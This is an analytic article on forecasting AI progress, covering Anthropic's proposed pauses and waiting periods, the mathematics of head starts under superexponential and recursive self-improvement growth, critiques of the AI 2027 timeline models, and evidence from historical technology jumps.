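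Anthropic has since delayed a different stage, pre-training, which gives a model its basic abilities. It moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. The next model could come out six weeks late but be better than if pre-training had started in November. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff into safety and security, on top of dozens who have already moved. This reduces capabilities research for as long as they stay there, so it may matter more than the six-week delay.

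Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei would like a law to set this period at 60 to 90 days at first, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, found the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control and calculated that the waits would add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's "extra year or two".

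Both totals assume that all progress stops during the wait and that no overhang builds up. Under the rule, though, researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research m times as fast as the one before, a wait of w days delays the milestone by w × (1 − 1/m) days. If each generation makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays the milestone by a little over two days, and six such waits delay it by 14 days. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by about three months. The delay would be much longer if a single new model could greatly speed up research, which is the situation Amodei wants the rule to guard against.

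OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Unlike a pause, such a cap has no length in months. A cap that stays below the milestone's threshold prevents the milestone from ever arriving, while one above it leaves the date unchanged.

A company that pauses alone can delay the milestone by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If the leader is one month ahead and stops for three months, a rival reaches the threshold first, only one month later than the leader would have. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. With a larger lead, American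 companies could pause for longer without a Chinese company reaching the milestone first.

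## What happens to a head start when AI speeds up AI research?

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If better AI speeds up this research, a gain today should bring the next gain sooner, and that gain should speed up research further. A four-month head start therefore seems likely to grow into a much longer one.

A head start doesn't grow in months when AI speeds up AI research. Feedback makes progress faster at higher levels of capability, whether AI reaches those levels early or late, so a head start of four months brings the whole acceleration forward by four months. The gap in capability between AI with the head start and AI without it does widen, which is probably why the intuition that a head start grows is so strong.

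### Why feedback doesn't multiply the months

A simple model of superexponential growth, in which each doubling is shorter than the last, is the power law from Ord's paper,

dA/dt = k × A^r,

with r above 1. (This r is an exponent, not the returns to research, λ/β, for which economists use the same letter.) The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Adding up the time needed for each small gain, from level A upwards without limit, gives

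time to the asymptote = A^(1−r) / (k × (r − 1)).

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Forecasters who use such models typically assume that something will stop the process before the asymptote, but that the curve may fit well for much of the rise.

Doubling A multiplies the time left to the asymptote by 2^(1−r), so it removes a fixed fraction, 1 − 2^(1−r), of that time. The time removed equals the time the doubling would have taken anyway, so the gain is not multiplied. For example, when r = 2, a doubling removes half the time left. If the asymptote is eight months away, the next doubling would take four months. A jump that supplies that doubling today saves those four months and does not shorten the other four.

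| r | Share of the remaining time that a doubling removes | Time to the asymptote if the next doubling takes 4 months | Months saved by a twofold jump today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 10% | 40 months | 4 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 13.7 months | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 months | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | 5.3 months | 4 |

The formulas for bursts and pauses also still hold, as long as a burst means progress at a multiple of the usual speed for each level.

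### Each doubling takes 10% less time

When METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the trend should be superexponential, with each doubling taking, for example, 10% less time than the one before. This rule is the power law with r at about 1.15. In the common example it gives:

| Capability rises | Time taken | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 4.0 months | 4.0 |
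| from 2 to 4 | 3.6 months | 7.6 |
| from 4 to 8 | 3.2 months | 10.8 |
| from 8 to 16 | 2.9 months | 13.8 |
| from 16 to 32 | 2.6 months | 16.4 |
| from 32 to 64 | 2.4 months | 18.7 |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a milestone six doublings away comes after 18.7 months, instead of 24 with a constant doubling time. In general, n doublings take D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1, where D is the length of the first doubling. However large n is, the total stays below 10 × D, which is 40 months here.

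Kokotajlo expected later doublings to go faster even without AI speeding up research, which he thought would shorten them further. He found it implausible that an AI could reliably do ten-year tasks and still need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, to manage 160-year tasks. At some point, he thought, it should be able to do tasks of any length as well as people can. He also argued that an AI that fails beyond a certain task length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. Going from one-day to ten-day tasks takes far fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks, so if AI learns skills at a constant rate, later doublings should take less time.

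Others in the discussion objected that METR scores absolute success, so even an AI that outperforms people need not have an infinite horizon, since people also fail at very long tasks. If human-level AI does require an infinite horizon, that extra requirement alone is a reason to expect the milestone later. The argument about skills is stronger because it gives a cause for faster doublings, but it assumes that AI learns the skills for long tasks as easily as those for short ones, even though there is less data on long tasks.

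The 10% figure is a guess. One of METR's authors agreed with much of the reasoning but thought it too speculative for the paper, because the choice between 10% and 20% could rest only on prior belief. At 20%, the milestone in the common example comes after 14.8 months and the asymptote after 20 months.

### Does the shortening follow capability?

A twofold jump today takes capability straight to level 2. If doubling times shorten as capability rises, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, as it would have at that level without the jump. The five remaining doublings take 14.7 months in total, so the jump saves four months.

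If the next doubling still takes four months after the jump, the remaining five take 16.4 months and the jump saves only 2.4. In effect, it has removed the last and shortest doubling from the sequence instead of the first and longest. The loss grows with distance:

| Threshold | Wait without a jump | Saved if the shortening follows capability | Saved if the next doubling still takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
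| 16 times today's level | 13.8 months | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 64 times | 18.7 months | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1,024 times | 26 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| About a million times | 35 months | 4 months | 16 days |

The larger saving applies if feedback makes doublings shorter, because an AI at level 2 is equally useful to researchers however it got there. It also applies under Kokotajlo's argument about skills, provided the jump supplies the skills that normally come with the new level. The smaller saving applies if the shortening depends on the date. For instance, if doublings get shorter because companies spend more on AI every year, a jump doesn't bring next year's spending forward.

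Even when the lead stays at four months, the gap in capability widens. The curve with the jump reaches level 64 in month 14.7, when the other is at about 21, so it has gone from twice as high to about three times as high. Ord warns that a company a few months behind could therefore fall much further behind in capability, which makes it more likely that one developer ends up dominant.

### A starting point that hardly mattered

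This choice caused problems for one of the models behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave about 40% weight to the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that under this rule the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had tested the model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

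The new starting horizon was 60 billion times shorter, which adds about 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years. But in the model, the first doubling still took 4.5 months and each later one was shorter. By the time the simulated AI's horizon was back at 15 minutes, it was doubling every three days. For a threshold of 1.5 months of human work, which one of the forecasters used, the wait under the 10% rule rises only from about 29 months to 45.

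The median date did move, to 2035, as one would expect from a model that gave most of its weight to other curves, in which extra doublings take longer. The test therefore exposed a fault in the superexponential part of the forecast, but the starting point still had some influence on the overall result.

If the shortening had depended on capability, the doublings below 15 minutes would have been longer than 4.5 months, and the climb from 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 160 years. That isn't believable either, since the rule was never meant to describe such weak systems. Zvi, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, agreed that the test had revealed a fault but thought it made little difference to a forecast that always started at 15 minutes. He suggested starting the acceleration only once the horizon is at least minutes long, because AI saves researchers little time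 before then.

But the fault also affects more realistic changes. If better measurements had put the starting horizon at 30 minutes, twice as high, the model would have moved the date by only 1.7 months under the 10% rule. If doubling times had shortened with capability instead, the date would have moved by the full 4.5 months. A forecaster who keeps the first doubling time fixed will therefore react too little to new evidence about the starting level.

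### The reply and the new model

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticisms, corrected mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that a forecast has to include important influences even when there is little data on them. Lifland later said that the corrections might move their median date significantly.

By then Lifland had changed the rule in an update, so that the shortening could begin at a later horizon, which the model drew at random in each run. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, but that the case for doublings getting easier is weaker for short tasks. If the shortening began at level 8 in the common example, the doublings would take 4, 4, 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, or 21.8 in total. A jump from level 1 to level 2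 would still save four months, since it wouldn't change where the faster doublings begin.

titotal didn't see what would cause such rapid growth at the far end of the curve. With the model's central values, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Neither computing power nor data nor the workforce changes much in five weeks, and the model counted the help from AI researchers separately. Past data can't settle the matter. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well, and one became infinite before 2030 while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

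The forecasters replaced the whole model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still extrapolates METR's trend, but uses it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The date then depends on how fast chips, researchers and AI assistance raise effective compute to that level. The model allows for both slower growth in these inputs and faster doublings, and users can choose a superexponential, exponential or subexponential horizon trend.

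The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. With median settings, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less of it to new data. The group has since moved its dates earlier.

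The new model also separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated coding, further progress depends increasingly on taste, because companies have only so much computing power for experiments. Doublings get faster if taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Some simulated runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until more chips arrive.

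### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

titotal's objection to the five-week leap concerns the last part of the curve, where the 10% rule fits ever more doublings into ever less time. Doublings can keep getting shorter without this happening. Ord gives the example

dA/dt = A × log(A).

Here the growth rate rises with capability, but too slowly for capability to become infinite in a finite time. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially.

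The difference lies in whether the doubling times add up to a finite total. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 2, the third 1.3 and the nth 4/n. The tenth takes 12 days, compared with about a month and a half under the 10% rule, but the total time still grows without limit as the doublings continue. By month 40, when the 10% rule reaches its asymptote, capability under this schedule has doubled more than 12,000 times and is still finite.

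Rising growth rates alone don't show that capability is approaching an asymptote. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be superexponential with no asymptote. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

An infinite time horizon also wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had become unlimited in any broader sense. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If the machine's reliability reaches 100%, that average becomes infinite, but the machine is only perfect at the job it already did. An infinite horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on METR's kinds of tasks, and the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Kokotajlo could therefore be right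 that the horizon will shoot upwards even if AI still has such limits.

### Each generation takes time to build

Feedback also happens in steps, because a company has to train a better AI, put it to work on research and use the results to build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by that date. An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so the asymptote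 comes after four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to develop, and a better pre-training method might take months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly unless the model itself improved. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up while AI shortens generation times, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

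In the common example, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes at least three months to build. The first three doublings follow the 10% rule and the rest take three months each. The milestone then comes after 19.8 months, compared with 18.7 without the minimum. A threshold of 1,024 times today's level takes 32 months instead of 26, and one of a million times today's level takes 62 instead of 35. The minimum therefore delays distant thresholds much more than nearby ones.

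The loop also makes a sudden jump worth less. Ord mentions equations of the form

dA/dt = f(A(t − T)),

in which today's progress depends on the capability AI had a time T ago. Suppose a company finds a way to double its model's capability today, but the gains of the next six months come from research that older models have already done. The extra capability can't add to progress until it has gone round the loop. With steady doubling, a jump by a factor k eventually leaves capability higher by a factor of

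1 + (k − 1) / (1 + T × ln(2)/D).

If capability doubles every four months (D) and the loop takes six months (T), a twofold jump eventually leaves capability about 1.5 times what it would have been, so the head start settles at 2.3 months instead of four. If the loop takes three months, it settles at 2.9 months. The value of a jump therefore depends on how quickly a company can put the better system to work. Moving the whole curve forward still gains the full time, because the research in progress moves forward too.

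### When a gain changes the pace

Some gains permanently speed up research rather than only bringing the existing curve forward. If a discovery makes research m times as productive from then on, dA/dt becomes m × f(A) at every later level, and the remaining time falls from R to R/m, as it does with any lasting increase in pace.

Under the 10% rule, a discovery that makes all progress 25% faster cuts the wait in the common example from 18.7 months to 15. That saves 3.7 months, slightly less than the four months saved by a twofold jump. For a threshold of 1,024 times today's level, the faster pace saves 5.2 months, while the jump still saves four. But superexponential growth limits the benefit of a faster pace. No threshold is more than 40 months away, so the saving can never exceed eight months, whereas under steady doubling it would keep growing as the threshold rises.

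It can be hard to tell whether a new system brings a jump in capability or a change in pace. A better training recipe that makes the next model more capable is a jump. If that model speeds up research only as much as any model at its level would, the speed-up is already part of f(A). A tool for designing experiments that makes researchers more productive at every level of AI capability, without altering the model, changes the pace. That change is permanent only if nobody would soon have built the tool anyway.

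A forecaster can also count the speedup from AI twice. In the discussion of METR's trend, one participant argued that AI had been making programmers more productive for about two years, so the trend already included the effect. Kokotajlo agreed that AI was speeding up progress, but thought the effect was still only a few percent, too small to see in the data. If he was right, the trend would steepen as the effect grew. If the effect was already large, a forecaster who added it to the measured trend would predict the milestone too early.

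More productive research speeds up only the algorithmic part of AI progress. If that part accounts for 53% of progress, a 25% increase in research productivity raises the total pace by 13%. With steady doubling, this saves 2.8 of the 24 months, compared with 4.8 if all progress were 25% faster.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and co-authors, 2026) examines what happens if AI can do research as well as people. According to Ord, its approach leads to the earlier equation for AI that does all the research, with A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If the supply of chips stays fixed, doublings get shorter when this exponent is above 1, that is, when λ exceeds β. The extra research from more efficient AI then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

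How much shorter each doubling gets depends on the difference between λ and β. With the values in *GATE*, 0.4 and 0.32, each doubling would take about 5% less time than the one before. With Chan and colleagues' values, 1.40 and 1.01, it would take about 24% less. If the first doubling took four months, the climb in the common example would last 21 months with the first pair and 13.5 months with the second, even though the two pairs imply similar returns to research.

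People still do much of the work in AI research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use a more general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their test uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

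In their basic model, better algorithms affect further algorithmic progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. The condition is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

In Jones's model, the direct effect is 1 − β. If this and the effect of the loop through AI capability add up to more than 1, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve. If they total exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if they total less than 1, it slows unless outside inputs keep growing. With β = 0.3, the direct effect is 0.7, so the loop has to add more than 0.3 for the growth rate to rise.

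Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if one more unit of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents came into use, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They conclude that the feedback loops appear to be strengthening but aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

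This is a rough calculation, as they acknowledge. Engineers' own reports are a weak guide to research productivity, and the figure has been rising recently, so a constant 9% would describe it poorly. Progress can also accelerate when the condition isn't met, because companies keep adding chips and staff. Faster progress at Anthropic, for example, wouldn't by itself show that AI could sustain the acceleration alone.

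A head start can still save time when the total is below 1. If companies keep expanding their other inputs fast enough for capability to double every four months, the head start fades as if β were 1 minus the total. At a total of 0.9, a twofold jump still saves 2.8 of the original four months in the common example. If the other inputs stopped growing, progress would slow, but growth would be level-driven and the head start would stay the same in months.

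Even if the condition is met, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop could weaken if AI can't do some parts of research or if companies run short of data or computing power for experiments. Ord notes that progress could become dangerously fast even without a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

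The acceleration might also be confined to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Feedback could greatly improve the narrow capabilities while the broad ones improve slowly, perhaps because they depend more on real-world data. In that case, a forecaster should expect AI to reach a given score on AI research tasks much sooner, but might have little reason to change the date for automating most office work.

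## After past jumps in technology, did the lead last?

The growth models in the previous sections differ on how much of a head start lasts, and AI's record is too short to show which is right. Other technologies have longer records, which show what happened after costs fell or performance rose unexpectedly. The two standard ways to model such a record statistically lead to opposite conclusions about whether a jump brings a milestone closer.

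### A fixed trend or a random walk

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of capability, so that y rises by 1 with each doubling, and let D be the doubling time in months. One description is a fixed trend line with random errors around it:

y(t) = y(0) + t/D + e(t).

Each month's error e(t) is independent of the last, so an unusually good month has no effect on the next one. The other description is a random walk with drift:

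y(t) = y(t − 1) + 1/D + n(t).

In this model, each month starts from where the previous month ended, so a shock n(t) changes the level of capability permanently. Capability then grows from that level by an average of 1/D doublings a month.

Suppose capability jumps fourfold today in the common example. The central forecasts are then:

| Month | Without the jump | Jump around a fixed trend | Jump in a random walk |
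|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 256 |

If progress follows a fixed trend, the milestone stays in month 24. Existing AI systems don't normally get worse, so progress would pause, with no new record until the trend line reaches level 4 in month 8. If progress follows a random walk, the milestone comes in month 16.

For a random walk that moves continuously, the expected time to the threshold is the distance in doublings divided by the drift. With a drift of 1/D, this equals the remaining time under steady doubling, so a jump brings the expected date forward by the same amount. Random shocks spread out the possible dates without changing the average. If a typical monthly shock is a quarter of a doubling, the standard deviation of the arrival date is about five months without the jump and four with it.

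A random walk is level-driven growth with shocks added. A fixed trend is an extreme form of calendar-driven growth, in which the schedule alone sets the level. Jones's model lies between the two because a lead in it fades over months or years.

### The same question about national economies

Economists faced this choice when they studied recessions. If output follows a fixed trend, it returns to that trend after a recession, but if it follows a random walk, the loss is permanent. Nelson and Plosser (1982) tested both models on a range of economic data in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. According to Simkins, in *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, they argued persuasively that a wide variety of series fit the random-walk family better than a simple fixed trend. Some economists later concluded that an unexpected 1% rise in national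 output should raise the long-run forecast by more than 1%.

Simkins notes that the finding depended on the kind of trend it was tested against, and that several later authors got different results by changing it. For example, a trend line with a single bend can look much like a random walk. Rudebusch (1992) found in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* that the trend and random-walk models describe many of the series very differently, so the choice between them also matters in practice.

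*Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* suggests a better question, how much of the movement in American output is lasting, but concludes that the existing data can't give an accurate answer. The same question applies to milestones. If only one of the two doublings in a fourfold jump lasts, the head start is four months instead of eight.

### The costs of 53 technologies

The best evidence on technology comes from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer. It kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the other 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity.

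They then forecast later costs from each past date, using only the six most recent years of data available at that date. Each forecast started from the latest cost and continued at the average recent rate, as a random walk implies. With horizons of up to 20 years, this produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

Farmer and Lafond also measured how much each technology's yearly change typically strayed from its average. Dividing that by the average change expresses a typical surprise as time, just as dividing a jump by the drift does:

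| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical yearly surprise, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 6 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 10 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 12 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 18 |
| Aluminium (primary) | 2% | about 48 |

Even in technologies known for steady progress, costs regularly moved at least half a year ahead of or behind schedule. If those shocks last, a forecaster should shift all later forecast dates after each one.

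The random-walk model predicts that the squared forecast error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, five in the main test. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate. The second comes from a wrong estimate of the average rate, which does more damage the further ahead the forecast goes. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year and 100 for 20 years, so a typical error should be about nine times larger at 20 years. The actual errors grew at about this rate.

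This match is weaker evidence for lasting jumps than it looks. At 20 years, the second term accounts for 80% of the squared error, and misestimating the slope would cause the same kind of error even if costs followed a fixed trend. Short forecasts are more informative. If shocks were temporary, forecasts from the trend line would be more accurate than forecasts from the latest cost, which would carry this year's shock into every later year. Farmer and Lafond found instead that the random walk, which starts from the latest cost, was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

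Their data even suggests that a lead grows a little at first. The squared errors were about twice what a plain random walk predicts, so they added a term in which part of each year's shock repeats the year after:

change in y = drift + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1).

A surprise of size v produces a lasting change of (1 + θ) × v. A θ of 0.63 best matched the errors, and would turn an eight-month head start into 13 months. Part of that θ probably comes from using yearly averages. If a price falls in July and stays down, that year's average includes only half the fall, and the rest appears in the next year's. Averaging a plain random walk in this way produces a θ of about 0.27, which is also the mean Farmer and Lafond got from the individual technologies after removing eight outliers. They couldn't establish whether it was correct to use a single θ for every technology.

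Some shocks did reverse. Solar modules became much more expensive than their trend implied in the early 2000s, when refined silicon was scarce, and prices fell back towards the trend once suppliers had expanded. Shortages are temporary, but knowledge of a better manufacturing method usually persists, so the cause of a jump gives some indication of whether it will last.

The same records show that the pace was fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts by using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, roughly as expected if each technology had a constant average rate. If jumps usually changed the pace for good, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting fail. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to check this.

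It is less clear what kept the pace stable. Wright's law, another explanation of falling costs, ties them to the total quantity produced so far instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules and found that their forecasts nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Trying to speed up progress by making more units early would lower costs sooner only if production drives the fall.

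### Jumps worth a century of progress

Yearly surprises in cost are mostly small. The main source on very large jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. This is the head start described in the earlier sections, measured against the old trend.

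Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many of these came from patchy data that left the earlier trend unclear. Only ten events caused a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the past trend. Grace, one of the researchers, counts another five clear jumps of between ten and 100 years (Grace 2020).

The study wasn't designed to test whether leads last, but some of its data is relevant. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at 106 knots. This raised the speed at which an army could deliver a weapon across the ocean by as much as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the old trend had been fixed, nobody would have beaten that speed until about 2270. Instead, aircraft reached 174 knots in 1938 and 288 in 1945, and an intercontinental missile reached about 10,000 in 1957.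 Progress continued from the new level, much faster than before.

The lead from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, disappeared. AI Impacts estimates that the cable represented 2,085 years of progress in message speed, but it stopped working after about three weeks, and messages went by ship again until a new cable opened in 1866. Data that includes only record speeds doesn't show such reversals, because the record stays the same when speeds drop.

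### How often did the pace change afterwards?

AI Impacts describes four marked changes of pace among its 21 case studies, without giving an overall count:

| Measure | Turning point | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | New ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
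| Land speed record | First jet-propelled vehicle | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years |

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and for decades researchers raised that temperature slowly. In 1987 the ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record by about 57 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at the old pace. A threshold 100 kelvin above the old record had been 244 years away at that pace, and the jump alone would have cut this to 104. At the new pace, the remaining 43 kelvin would take under eight years. A forecaster who correctly treated the jump as lasting but assumed the old pace would have been wrong by almost a century, because the discovery also opened up a family of materials to explore. The faster pace may not have lasted long, since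 the study counts jumps in this series only up to 1993.

With books, it's hard to tell whether there was a jump at all, because the data has only one point every 50 or 100 years and a faster pace can look like a jump between points. If the doubling time simply fell from 104 years to 43, with no sudden rise, production would grow as much in the next century as it would have in 242 years at the old pace. The method would count the extra 142 years as a jump.

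The choice of trend can also create or remove a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Using a hyperbolic trend also removes every jump of more than ten years from the record of British warship sizes.

These cases can't show how common jumps are in general, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had one. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The selection probably also affects the changes of pace, because people remember an invention better if rapid progress followed it.

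### From these records to AI

Farmer and Lafond used only unit costs because these are comparable across technologies. AI capability has no such unit. A fourfold fall in the cost of running an AI system doesn't make it four times as capable, and Nguyen and Fithian showed that even equal multiples of METR's time horizon can be very unequal gains in capability. The size of a jump in past technologies also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy per weight of explosive, but they didn't clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Of the 88 jumps in the AI Impacts study, 73 were in simple features of products, such as the height of buildings. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose had only two jumps in total, each worth less than a century of progress. A jump on an AI benchmark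 may likewise overstate the gain in useful work.

AI Impacts included two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and found no jump of ten years in either. This offers limited reassurance because ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. At a doubling time of four months, a ten-year jump would require a billionfold gain. The fourfold jump in the common example is worth only eight months, so it would not be counted.

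Later statistical work on AI measures mostly tests whether the rate of progress has changed. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, fitted separate lines before and after each possible date to look for a break in the trend. It found a clear break in December 2025 on one measure, but a possible break on the same date in another wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. Both methods can detect a change of pace, but neither estimates how much of a shock lasts.

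Even the shape of the underlying trend is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four fit about equally well. Three of them reach a 125-year time horizon, on average, between late 2029 and mid-2032, while the fourth levels off and almost never reaches it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats the record as two S-curves, one for basic abilities and a later one for reasoning. On that view, each new method raises capability until its gains run out, so continued growth depends on another breakthrough. METR's later measurements don't show the plateau that paper projected, but the test for a fixed trend still depends on which of these curves the forecaster takes as the trend.

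A longer series would help, but the tests used to measure progress keep changing. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven AI systems on METR's old and new task suites and found that a gap of one doubling on the old suite became about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake part of that change for progress. Costa also found that 73% of the quantitative results in his sample came from METR's programme. These results share tasks and methods, so their errors may be related, and they provide less information than the same number of independent results.

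Measurement error also makes real gains look temporary. If a system scores well partly by luck, the next one will probably score closer to the old trend line, even if every true gain in capability lasts. After a twofold jump, the two models' forecasts differ by only one doubling, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone was about two doublings wide. Testing the same system again on fresh tasks would help separate luck from the true gain, which is the only part that can bring the milestone forward.

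## Was AI's gain from 2024 to 2026 a jump or a faster pace?

AI progress seems to have sped up twice since 2024. The first speed-up came in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The second began around October 2025, and the best evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic. Both times, the data fit a jump combined with a faster pace well but fit a jump alone poorly. It's less clear how long the faster pace will last, or whether it extends to work that a computer can't grade.

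### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, which for the horizon means steady doubling. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allows a jump in level and a change in slope. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five could curve upwards, the most extreme of them towards a vertical asymptote.

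A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a simple one, even if it predicts badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve only to data before a cut-off and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. Epoch then added one more data point and repeated the test. For METR's horizon, the first cut-off was January 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

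Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch says reasoning models appear to have driven the acceleration, but within the same few months companies also let models use more computing power per answer and trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning.

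When a jump and a faster pace come together, they save less time than the sum of their separate savings. In the common example, a fourfold jump alone saves eight months and a doubled pace alone saves 12, but together they save 16. This is because the jump leaves work that would take 16 months at the old pace, and doubling the pace cuts that to eight, saving eight months instead of 12.

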